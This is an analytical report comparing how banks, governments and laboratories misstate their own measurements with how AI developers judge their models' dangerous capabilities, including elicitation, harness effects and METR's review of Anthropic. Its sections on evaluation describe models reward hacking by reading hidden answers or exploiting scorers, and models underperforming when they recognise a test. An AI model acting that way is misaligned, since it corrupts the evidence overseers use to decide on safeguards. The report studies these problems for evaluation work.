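Such differences affect how much capital a bank must hold. For a typical loan in the sample, cutting the estimated default risk from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent would reduce the required capital by about a sixth.

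A bank with little capital may be less cautious and sincerely see less risk. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time, and found that its risk estimates also tended to be lower when it had less capital. The link was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves the bank more, and for loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about. The estimates of banks with little capital also predicted the interest they charged less accurately, so those banks seem to have left relevant information out of the figures they gave the regulator.

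The study measures bias relative to other banks, so it cannot show which bank was right or reveal an error they all shared. The German study is stronger on this point because it could check the estimates against defaults.

Comparing banks' estimates could also make them less independent, and so make the comparison less useful. A bank that knows the regulator will question outliers has a reason to report what it expects the others to report. Regulators can limit this by collecting the estimates before any bank sees another's, and by continuing to check the median against later defaults.

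### A floor under modelled capital

The Basel Committee, the international body that writes these standards, responded in 2017 by limiting how far a bank could lower its measured risk by using its own models. Under the revised rules, which countries are still phasing in, the total risk a bank calculates with its models cannot count as less than 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard formula. The Committee also set minimum values for some of the estimates used in the models.

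Suppose the standard formula requires 100 units of capital, and a bank's honest estimate of its risk would require 90. The bank could previously report 60 and hold 60. It must now hold at least 72.5, so the floor removes a good part of the reward for understating risk. But the bank can still gain by reporting 75, and the floor does not make that report more accurate.

The main objection is that a floor also reduces the reward for honest measurement. A bank with very safe loans, whose honest model gives a capital requirement of 50, must still hold 72.5. If it replaces some of those loans with riskier ones that pay more interest, and its honest figure rises to 70, its requirement stays at 72.5. Below the floor, the bank can't reduce the capital it must hold by measuring risk well or by avoiding it.

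The rules before Basel II put loans into a few broad classes with a fixed capital charge for each, and critics complained that a bank could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in a class. Behn and colleagues nonetheless think that simpler rules with less discretion may work better when regulators cannot detect misreporting. Their evidence supports limiting discretion, but not any particular level for the floor. A floor mainly limits the damage from a bad estimate, so a regulator that wants better estimates needs another rule as well.

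### Government forecasts and outside experts

A government that forecasts too healthy a budget can promise spending now and explain the shortfall later. The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011). The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and longer-range forecasts were more so.

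| Years ahead | Average optimism about the budget balance, as a share of GDP | Average optimism about growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 per cent | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 per cent | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 per cent | 1.8 |

Frankel's data extend into the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, which surprised almost everyone and somewhat exaggerates the average by making earlier forecasts look worse. Frankel and Jesse Schreger later found, in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), that governments were especially optimistic when their deficits already exceeded the European Union's ceiling of 3 per cent of GDP. The crisis does not explain this pattern. Those governments had to show that the deficit would soon fall, and they forecast that it would.

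Chile, where Frankel found no such optimism, has panels of outside experts make two of the most important estimates in its budget. Its budget rule ties spending to the income the state would have if the economy were on trend and copper, the main export, sold at its long-run price. A finance minister who could choose the trend and the copper price could justify almost any budget. Each member of the copper panel estimates the average price over the next ten years, and the ministry drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest.

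Chile's copper panel pools independent estimates from experts who have no department to fund. But pooling does not remove an error that the experts share. For the 2006 budget, the panel put the long-run copper price at 99 cents a pound. The price averaged about 305 cents that year, and its yearly average stayed above 200 cents throughout the following decade. The experts had all lived through years of cheap copper and few foresaw how much China would buy, so dropping the highest and lowest estimates could not correct the error. The low estimate happened to be prudent, because it made Chile save much of the windfall, but a panel formed after a long boom could set the price too high.

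One country's experience cannot prove that panels make governments budget more honestly, since a government willing to give up the estimate may have been more honest to begin with. Studies of independent fiscal councils, public bodies that produce or review budget forecasts, cover more countries. Frankel and Schreger found that forecasts were less optimistic in eurozone countries where an independent body supplied them. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, likewise found that European countries with councils had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. But councils were not assigned at random, so the governments that had them may also have been more honest to begin with.

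Independence does not prevent ordinary mistakes either. In 2010 Britain made a new Office for Budget Responsibility responsible for its official forecasts. For years the Office predicted that productivity growth would soon return to its rate before the 2008 financial crisis, and it did not cut that assumption substantially until November 2017. The Office had no government budget to defend, and many private forecasters had expected a similar recovery.

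### Laboratories that measure the same object

National measurement laboratories keep their countries' standards for quantities such as mass, time and voltage. Each declares its own capabilities, for example that it can calibrate a one-kilogram weight to within 0.03 milligrams. A smaller margin of error brings prestige and customers, so laboratories have an incentive to overstate their precision. Under a 1999 arrangement, a laboratory must support its declaration with a quality system, a review by specialists from other laboratories, and results from comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same object. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures publishes the accepted capabilities and the comparison results in an open database.

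In a typical comparison, laboratories take turns measuring the same weight. Each sends its result and stated uncertainty to a coordinator before learning the others' results. If a result looks odd, the coordinator can ask the laboratory to check for mistakes, but does not reveal whether the result was too high or too low, or by how much. The laboratory then cannot adjust its answer towards the others', as Barnett seems to have done after hearing of Einstein's result.

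The coordinator judges a result by dividing its difference from the reference value by the combined uncertainty:

score = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ √(U² + R²)

*U* is the laboratory's stated uncertainty and *R* is the uncertainty of the reference value, which in this simple version comes from other laboratories. Both are twice the standard uncertainty, so an accurately stated range should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. A score between −1 and 1 supports the laboratory's claim.

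Suppose the laboratory measures the weight at 0.08 milligrams over a kilogram, with a stated uncertainty of 0.03. The reference value is 0.02 milligrams over, with an uncertainty of 0.04. The difference is 0.06 and the combined uncertainty is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, so the score is 1.2. The laboratory has claimed more precision than it can support, and must find the fault, declare a larger uncertainty or withdraw the claim.

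If it had stated an uncertainty of 0.06, the combined uncertainty would have been about 0.072 and the same result would have scored 0.83 and passed, but its published capability would have been half as good. A more ambitious claim looks better to customers but is more likely to fail. German banks faced no comparable trade-off, because a low estimate of risk immediately reduced the capital they had to hold, and any evidence against the estimate came years later.

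The system does not make every laboratory's stated precision correct. The laboratories in Bailey's data disagreed by the equivalent of a score above 1 or below −1 far more often than their stated uncertainties implied. A laboratory can also take more care over a comparison than over a customer's weight, and laboratories that use the same flawed method will agree. No trial has tested laboratories with and without comparisons, so the case for the rule rests on the errors it exposes and the reasoning about incentives.

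### The evidence for each rule

The evidence is weakest for publishing the audits. The improvement in Gujarat did not depend on publication, since the audits went to the regulator and the factory. The laboratories publish their results as part of a larger system, so the effect of publication alone is unclear. Law and Other Things criticises India's new rules for not requiring anyone to publish the audits. This is a reasonable point about citizens' access to information, but it does not show that publication would make the audits more accurate. Publication most plausibly helps when readers can compare a claim with a second measurement, as they can in the laboratories' database.

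| Rule | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the assessed body chooses the assessor | Random assignment was part of the Gujarat package, which cut false reports by about 80 per cent (Duflo and colleagues). Budget forecasts are less optimistic where independent bodies make them. | The effect of assignment alone. Countries that accept independent forecasts may already be more honest. |
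| Someone other than the assessed body pays | Central payment was also part of the Gujarat package. Credit ratings differed more when an agency paid by the rated companies had more business at stake. | The effect of payment alone, and how high the fee must be. |
| An independent team repeats some measurements, with consequences for the assessor | Repeat readings were part of the Gujarat package, and reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on them. Approval and yearly validation did not stop German banks from understating risk (Behn and colleagues). | Whether the effect lasts, and whether the checkers stay honest. |
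| Several bodies assess a common test object | Banks' estimates for the same loans differed consistently, and were lower at banks with less capital (Plosser and Santos). Laboratory comparisons expose claims of excessive precision. | How much comparison improves later estimates. It cannot reveal an error that everyone shares. |
| Someone publishes the results | Laboratories publish their capabilities and comparison results together. | Whether publication has any effect of its own on accuracy. |

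## How can AI developers misjudge their models' dangerous capabilities?

A German bank needed its supervisor's approval before it could use its own risk model to determine how much capital it held. An AI developer has more freedom, because it usually writes the capability threshold that triggers its safeguards and then decides whether its model has reached it. Laws in California and, from January 2027, New York require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. But these laws set no minimum standard for the plan, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

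### What the developer has to decide

Developers mostly set dangerous-capability thresholds for biology, cyber and automated research. They ask whether a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, how far it could break into well-defended systems without human help, and whether it could do the work of their own researchers.

Testers cannot let novices try to make biological weapons with a model's help, so they use safer substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems, and infer the model's dangerous ability from the score.

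Developers often add safeguards before they know for certain whether a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 for this reason.

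OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" as a precaution. In August, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the next level up. In September, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first model at that level.

Anthropic has also concluded that models were below a threshold. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. In June it wrote in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

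When a developer says "we cannot rule it out" about a dangerous capability, it is being cautious, as were the worst-case estimates of Soviet missiles. A reader who takes the statement as a prediction will usually overrate the model. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected does 20 times as much harm as protecting a harmless one, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 ÷ (20 + 1), or about 5 per cent. A developer that puts the chance at 10 per cent should therefore act, even though it thinks the model is probably not dangerous. It could make this clear by publishing the probability alongside the decision.

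### Which answer pays?

A high estimate of a model's capabilities helps its developer attract customers and investors. Anthropic was preparing for its stock-market debut in 2026 when it invited an outside group to study how fast its models were improving, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even announcing that a model is too dangerous to release freely may have some commercial value, since such a model is presumably good at ordinary work as well. But a developer gains from a low estimate when a model is near a threshold for dangerous capabilities, because a model that reaches the threshold may need more testing, closer monitoring and limits on who can use it, all of which can delay its release.

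The more a developer advertises its model's productivity gains to customers, the harder it is to argue that the model is far below the threshold for automated research. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that heavy users on its staff estimated a median productivity gain of two times, and that the model was close to the top score on all its tests of automated research. wunan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, quotes a response from Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Wijk suspected the staff had overstated their gain, but he also thought Anthropic had given very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration of AI research.

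A reader who knew a developer's habits could adjust for them with the odds formula applied to Team B above. The table uses illustrative percentages to compare a developer that is reluctant to announce that a model has reached a threshold with one that announces this as a precaution.

| Developer | Announces "reached" when the model has | Announces "reached" when it has not | Effect of "reached" on the odds that it has | Effect of "not reached" on the odds that it has not |
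|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 50 per cent | 5 per cent | Multiplies them by 10 | Multiplies them by 1.9 |
| Precautionary | 90 per cent | 30 per cent | Multiplies them by 3 | Multiplies them by 7 |

If a developer is reluctant to announce that a model has reached a danger threshold, its announcement is strong evidence, but its reassurance means little. If a developer tends to announce thresholds as a precaution, its reassurance deserves more weight than its announcement. Nobody knows how often OpenAI or Anthropic errs in each direction, and a developer could be reluctant in one area and precautionary in another, so listing incentives does not show whether a given estimate is too high or too low.

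### Testers who give up too early

A tester can underrate a model by not trying hard enough to draw out its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, tries to draw out more by rewording prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards and building software to support it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI thought it still had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user could.

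OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still improving at the highest budget. If a developer set its threshold at half the tasks and its model completed 35 per cent of them with the smaller budget, a proportional gain of 59 per cent would take the score to 56 per cent, past the threshold. A typical gain would be smaller, but a score that is still rising with the budget is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

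A low success rate can also look safer than it is. If a model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts and each attempt costs $200, a success costs $4,000 on average. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked may need only one success, which is why OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

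Elicitation can also make the estimate too high. If testers tune their prompts and software on the same tasks they use for the final score, the score partly reflects that tuning. AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Testing with a budget that no plausible attacker could afford also exaggerates the danger from ordinary criminals, even if it correctly measures what the model can do.

Limited time makes testers more likely to underestimate a model's dangerous capabilities. AISI's lightest tests are automated and take a few days, while its most thorough ones use experts and sometimes volunteers, and can take several weeks. A worrying result in the quick tests leads to the slower ones. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but although testers usually discover when a quick test has raised a false alarm, they may never learn that it missed a dangerous capability. AISI described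 it as an open question how far the quick tests can substitute for the slower ones.

### One model, two harnesses

The harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and retries, can change a score as much as the choice of model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

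Although ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous capability, OpenAI found a similar effect on its cyber ranges, where GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction. Compaction preserves the important parts of a long task as the record of it grows. Without it, the model may lose track of what it has already tried.

Both of Astra's scores are valid because they measure different things. OpenAI's playbook recommends a shared harness for comparing models and the strongest credible one for finding out what a single model can do. A capability threshold concerns what someone could get the model to do, so it should be tested with the strongest harness. A developer that advertises scores from a sophisticated harness should use one at least as good when it tests for dangerous abilities. Readers can often check this in the published settings.

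OpenAI also asks outside testers to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding software, which would tend to raise the models' scores. Higher scores suit a company selling models, but in tests for dangerous capabilities they can also delay a release, so the request is not merely self-serving.

### Credit for cheating

A model can pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the answer in a hidden file or exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. Whether testers count such passes as successes can affect the result more than anything else about the test.

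METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5.4's horizon was roughly 13 hours on a first count, according to OpenAI's playbook. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure.

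The horizon moves so much partly because success rates tend to fall slowly as tasks get longer. If a model's success rate drops by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles, crediting it with 10 more points at every length doubles the horizon. There are also few long tasks to test models on. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, the number that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for the best models. With only 14 such tasks, reclassifying two or three could change the estimate noticeably.

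Counting every cheat as a failure can understate a model's capability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its honest success rate would have been between 40 and 60 per cent. A tester can narrow the range by closing the loopholes and rerunning the 20 tasks. Until then, it is better to publish both figures and state whether each counts cheats as failures or passes.

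### Leaked answers, broken tasks and refusals

A model's test score can be too high because of contamination, which means the model has seen the answers in its training data or finds them online during the test. Broken tasks usually make the score too low, because no model can complete a task if a file is missing or the scoring program rejects correct answers. Refusals also lower the score, even though a model that declines to help with a dangerous task may be able to do it. A model may also underperform when it recognises that it is being tested.

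These errors can offset one another and leave a total that looks unremarkable. The table gives an invented example.

| Type of task | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, and attempted | 60 | 36 |
| Answer leaked | 12 | 12 |
| Broken | 16 | 0 |
| Refused | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 48 |

The reported score is 48 per cent, but the model passed 60 per cent of the sound tasks it attempted. If the tester removes the broken and refused tasks but overlooks the leak, the score becomes 48 out of 72, or 67 per cent. Assuming the sound tasks are typical of the rest, the estimate has gone from 12 points too low to 7 points too high. A developer that looks only for faults that lower its score, or only for those that raise it, can therefore bias the result even if every correction it makes is valid.

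### Programmers who felt faster

Developers also ask their own staff how much a model helps them, especially when it scores too well on existing tests for them to reveal much. A randomised trial by METR in early 2025 gives a reason to distrust the answers. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from the open-source software projects they worked on, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Yet the programmers believed on average that AI had shortened the work by about a fifth, an estimate that was too favourable by about 40 percentage points.

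The slowdown result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18 per cent for the ten programmers who had taken part before, with an interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4 per cent (from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase). Both intervals include zero.

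METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because people had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

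A trial understates how much AI speeds programmers up if they withhold tasks on which it helps. Suppose 100 tasks would all take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60. AI then saves 20 per cent of the total time. If programmers withhold 20 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps, leaving 80 tasks in the trial, the measured saving falls to 12.5 per cent. METR thinks that AI probably was speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

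The follow-up did not overturn the finding about self-reports, which concerns people's judgement rather than the quality of the tools. But that well-known finding has a narrow basis, because the trial of 16 programmers is the only study METR (2026) knows of that has compared estimates with measured times for the same people and the same quantity.

### What staff surveys can show

People may also answer accurately but about the wrong thing. METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 asked how much faster AI made their work and, separately, how much more valuable. The median answer for speed was three times, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to two times. METR explains the difference with an academic who uses AI to make a website that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. If the website takes up a tenth of the working week, the apparent speed-up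 is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times

although the academic would not have bothered to make the website without AI and gains little from having it.

Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been better calibrated because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

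Speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. Suppose a researcher spends 60 per cent of the week writing code and AI makes that part 12 times as fast. The same work now takes 0.4 + 0.6/12 = 0.45 of a week, an overall speed-up of about 2.2 times. In informal polls in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model put their average gain at around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR, which was then assessing the company, treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reasons, which were that staff had put little effort into their answers and that an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

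Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but it has problems too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which may not be true if AI writes longer programs. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

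Staff surveys are a poor way to measure the size of a model's effect, though they can show change over time if the same people answer the same questions. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity. Managers might be less influenced by how the work feels, but they also have a stake in the answer.

### How much of the error comes from being the developer?

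Outside evaluators can also make every mistake described so far. AISI and METR have both had to improve their methods, and a university with too small a budget will underrate a model even though it gains nothing from the result. To show that developers are biased, someone would have to find errors that depend on the developers' stake in the result.

The closest evidence comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had scored near the top of most of Anthropic's relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide that the model was below the threshold for automated research. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

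The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic would have had a unanimous answer that gave little assurance. The wording also favoured a low estimate. A table in the survey asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", and Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out.

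Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one.

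Following up on only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures the respondents. Suppose eight of 16 employees think a model is close to a threshold and eight do not, but two people on each side misread the question and choose the wrong answer. The mistakes cancel out, so eight people still choose "close". If the company contacts only those eight, it will correct two of the mistakes, miss the other two, and report that six employees think the model is close when eight do.

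METR considered the selective follow-up a minor issue. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though largely because of its own tests and because, in months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. The survey has the faults one would expect if the company hoped for a low answer, but a disinterested team writing a questionnaire in a hurry could have made most of the same mistakes. One survey of 16 people is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

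The rest of the case is mostly argument. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue that developers who test their own models have a conflict of interest, and that how serious it is depends partly on whether outsiders can verify the results. They add that outside testers who depend on developers for work may also be tempted to please them. The argument is plausible, and the evidence from factory audits and bank lending supports it, but neither measures how biased AI developers are.

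Some evidence suggests that developers do not always underestimate their models. OpenAI placed Astra at its highest cyber level shortly before releasing it, when a lower level would have been more convenient. Outsiders can also underestimate AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected Anthropic's progress to speed up substantially.

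The German banks gave researchers a better test, because two banks could rate the same borrower while only one of them gained from a low figure. Two AI developers could run a similar test by each evaluating both companies' models with the same tasks, harness and budget, and recording its results before seeing the other's. If each developer found less danger in its own model than its rival found in that model, and the gap was larger when a model was near its owner's threshold, poor elicitation alone would not easily explain the pattern. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

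## How do outside estimates of AI capability compare with developers' own?

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, and in November they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This allows a comparison between a developer's estimate and an outsider's for the same company in the same year, though it is not the matched test of rival models described above.

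### What METR saw

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team had about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. The team took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. According to thezvi, the team could see benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and Anthropic's own studies of how fast its work was progressing.

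METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and its main figure comes from benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied. METR's estimate is therefore an independent interpretation of Anthropic's measurements, not a second set of measurements. If Anthropic had tested its older models badly, for example, the mistake would affect both organisations' estimates.

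The figures in circulation run from 1.5 to 12, largely because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Date | What it measured | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report | Up to 15 July 2026 | AI's effect on research speed | Less than 2 |
| Private version of that report | Up to 15 July 2026 | The same | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| METR's calculation from the private version | Up to 15 July 2026 | One of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 |
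| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Speed-up | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Before METR's reports | Acceleration | About 1.7 |
| METR's index estimate | October 2026 | Growth of a benchmark index since October 2025, against earlier growth | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement | October 2026 | Improvement on well-specified tasks, against March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
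| Informal staff polls | October 2026 | Each person's own productivity | About 12 |

### An index made from many benchmarks

One benchmark cannot track several years of progress, because early models score near zero on a hard test and later ones score near 100 per cent on an easy one. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability, *C*, and gives each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

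expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the benchmark's slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one 20 points above it 88 per cent. A computer finds the capability of each model, and the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, that best fit all the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared on the same scale, as long as a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

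Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which also covers its unreleased models. METR estimates that this version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

Combining benchmarks dilutes a fault in any one of them. If the answers to one test leak, models do better on it than their other results predict, and the rest of the data pull their estimated capability back down. A fault that all the benchmarks share looks exactly like capability. Suppose developers have started to train their models on exercises that resemble benchmark questions in general, and that this accounts for 4 of the 19 points. Real capability is then growing by 15 points a year and the true acceleration is 1.5. Adding fifty more benchmarks of the same kind would not reveal it. (A fault that raised every model's score by the same amount would not matter here, because it would cancel out of the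 growth rate.)

METR worries that Anthropic's index may overstate progress, because it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check and progress on messier work may be slower. METR also suggests that the index may err in the other direction, since its growth has sometimes understated growth in what models achieve in the real world.

The estimate also depends on the analyst's choices. According to Bot Mutiny, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is catching up. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', which would make the combined figure a poor guide to Anthropic's own progress.

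Estimates of acceleration also depend on the shape of the trend. When Epoch AI tests for acceleration, it compares seven kinds of trend, including a single straight line, a line with one break, and several curves. Two straight lines that meet in October 2025 give a single ratio between the new rate and the old, but a curve's slope changes continuously, so the ratio depends on which months the analyst compares. An analyst who places the break where the line happens to steepen will also tend to exaggerate the change, just as the best of ten test results is usually too high. Epoch's test for a break penalises the extra complexity, which reduces this problem.

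### Where the gaps come from

Part of the difference arises because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, which raised the Haiku system card's figure from 1.7 to 1.9, Infobae reports. The Indian Express lists three such models, one that finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The August report covered only the earliest, Model 2. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview.

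Anyone who could see only public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and then continued at its old rate. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders without access to those models lacked this evidence, and more careful analysis of the public models would not have supplied it.

Definitions matter at least as much. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast research would go without AI, whereas METR compared present progress with past progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic now moves at 1.9 times its old pace, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.18. Then

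1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

Anthropic could be improving its models nearly twice as fast as before but only 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI. If progress without AI would have slowed by now because the easy ideas had run out, the 1.6 figure would be higher. The 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card is a minimum, so it does not contradict a best estimate of 1.9.

The staff polls, which METR discounted for the reasons given above, measured the gain for individuals rather than for the company. The average reported gain had doubled in a few months, from about sixfold for people using Claude Mythos 5 to about twelvefold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company may both be right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

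In Cotra's model, progress comes from growth in training compute and from better software. If software supplies half the progress, it must improve three times as fast to double the total, because compute's contribution stays the same: ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. Improving software takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the pace of improvement grows with the square root of each, tripling it with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra allows a little more because ideas are getting harder to find, and estimates about 10 times.

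The match with the polls is weaker support than it looks, because different assumptions could have produced many other figures. If software supplies two-thirds of progress, it needs to improve only 2.5 times as fast, which takes about 6 times the labour. If labour also matters more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of the square root, less than 4 times the labour is enough. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. Still, the argument means we can't assume that staff who report a 12-fold gain are exaggerating sixfold.

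### What the public version left out

The private and public versions of the August report covered the same period, so new models and definitions cannot explain the difference between them. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording was firmer. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

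"Less than two" is not very informative when the figure is so close to 2. METR later estimated it at 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If one treats that interval as a range of probabilities, there is a roughly 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2.

The public wording favoured Anthropic in one respect, since its own policy requires it to act at a factor of 2. But the company's interests were mixed, because it was also preparing to sell shares. Outsiders know that the public and private versions differed only because Anthropic gave METR the private one. The estimates themselves give little reason to suspect bias, because Anthropic's private figure and METR's are much closer together than the 1.1 and 2.9 that METR could get from the same index by changing its analysis. Bias is a more plausible explanation for the wording, although a single report is weak evidence that Anthropic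 does this regularly.

### Has Anthropic reached its threshold?

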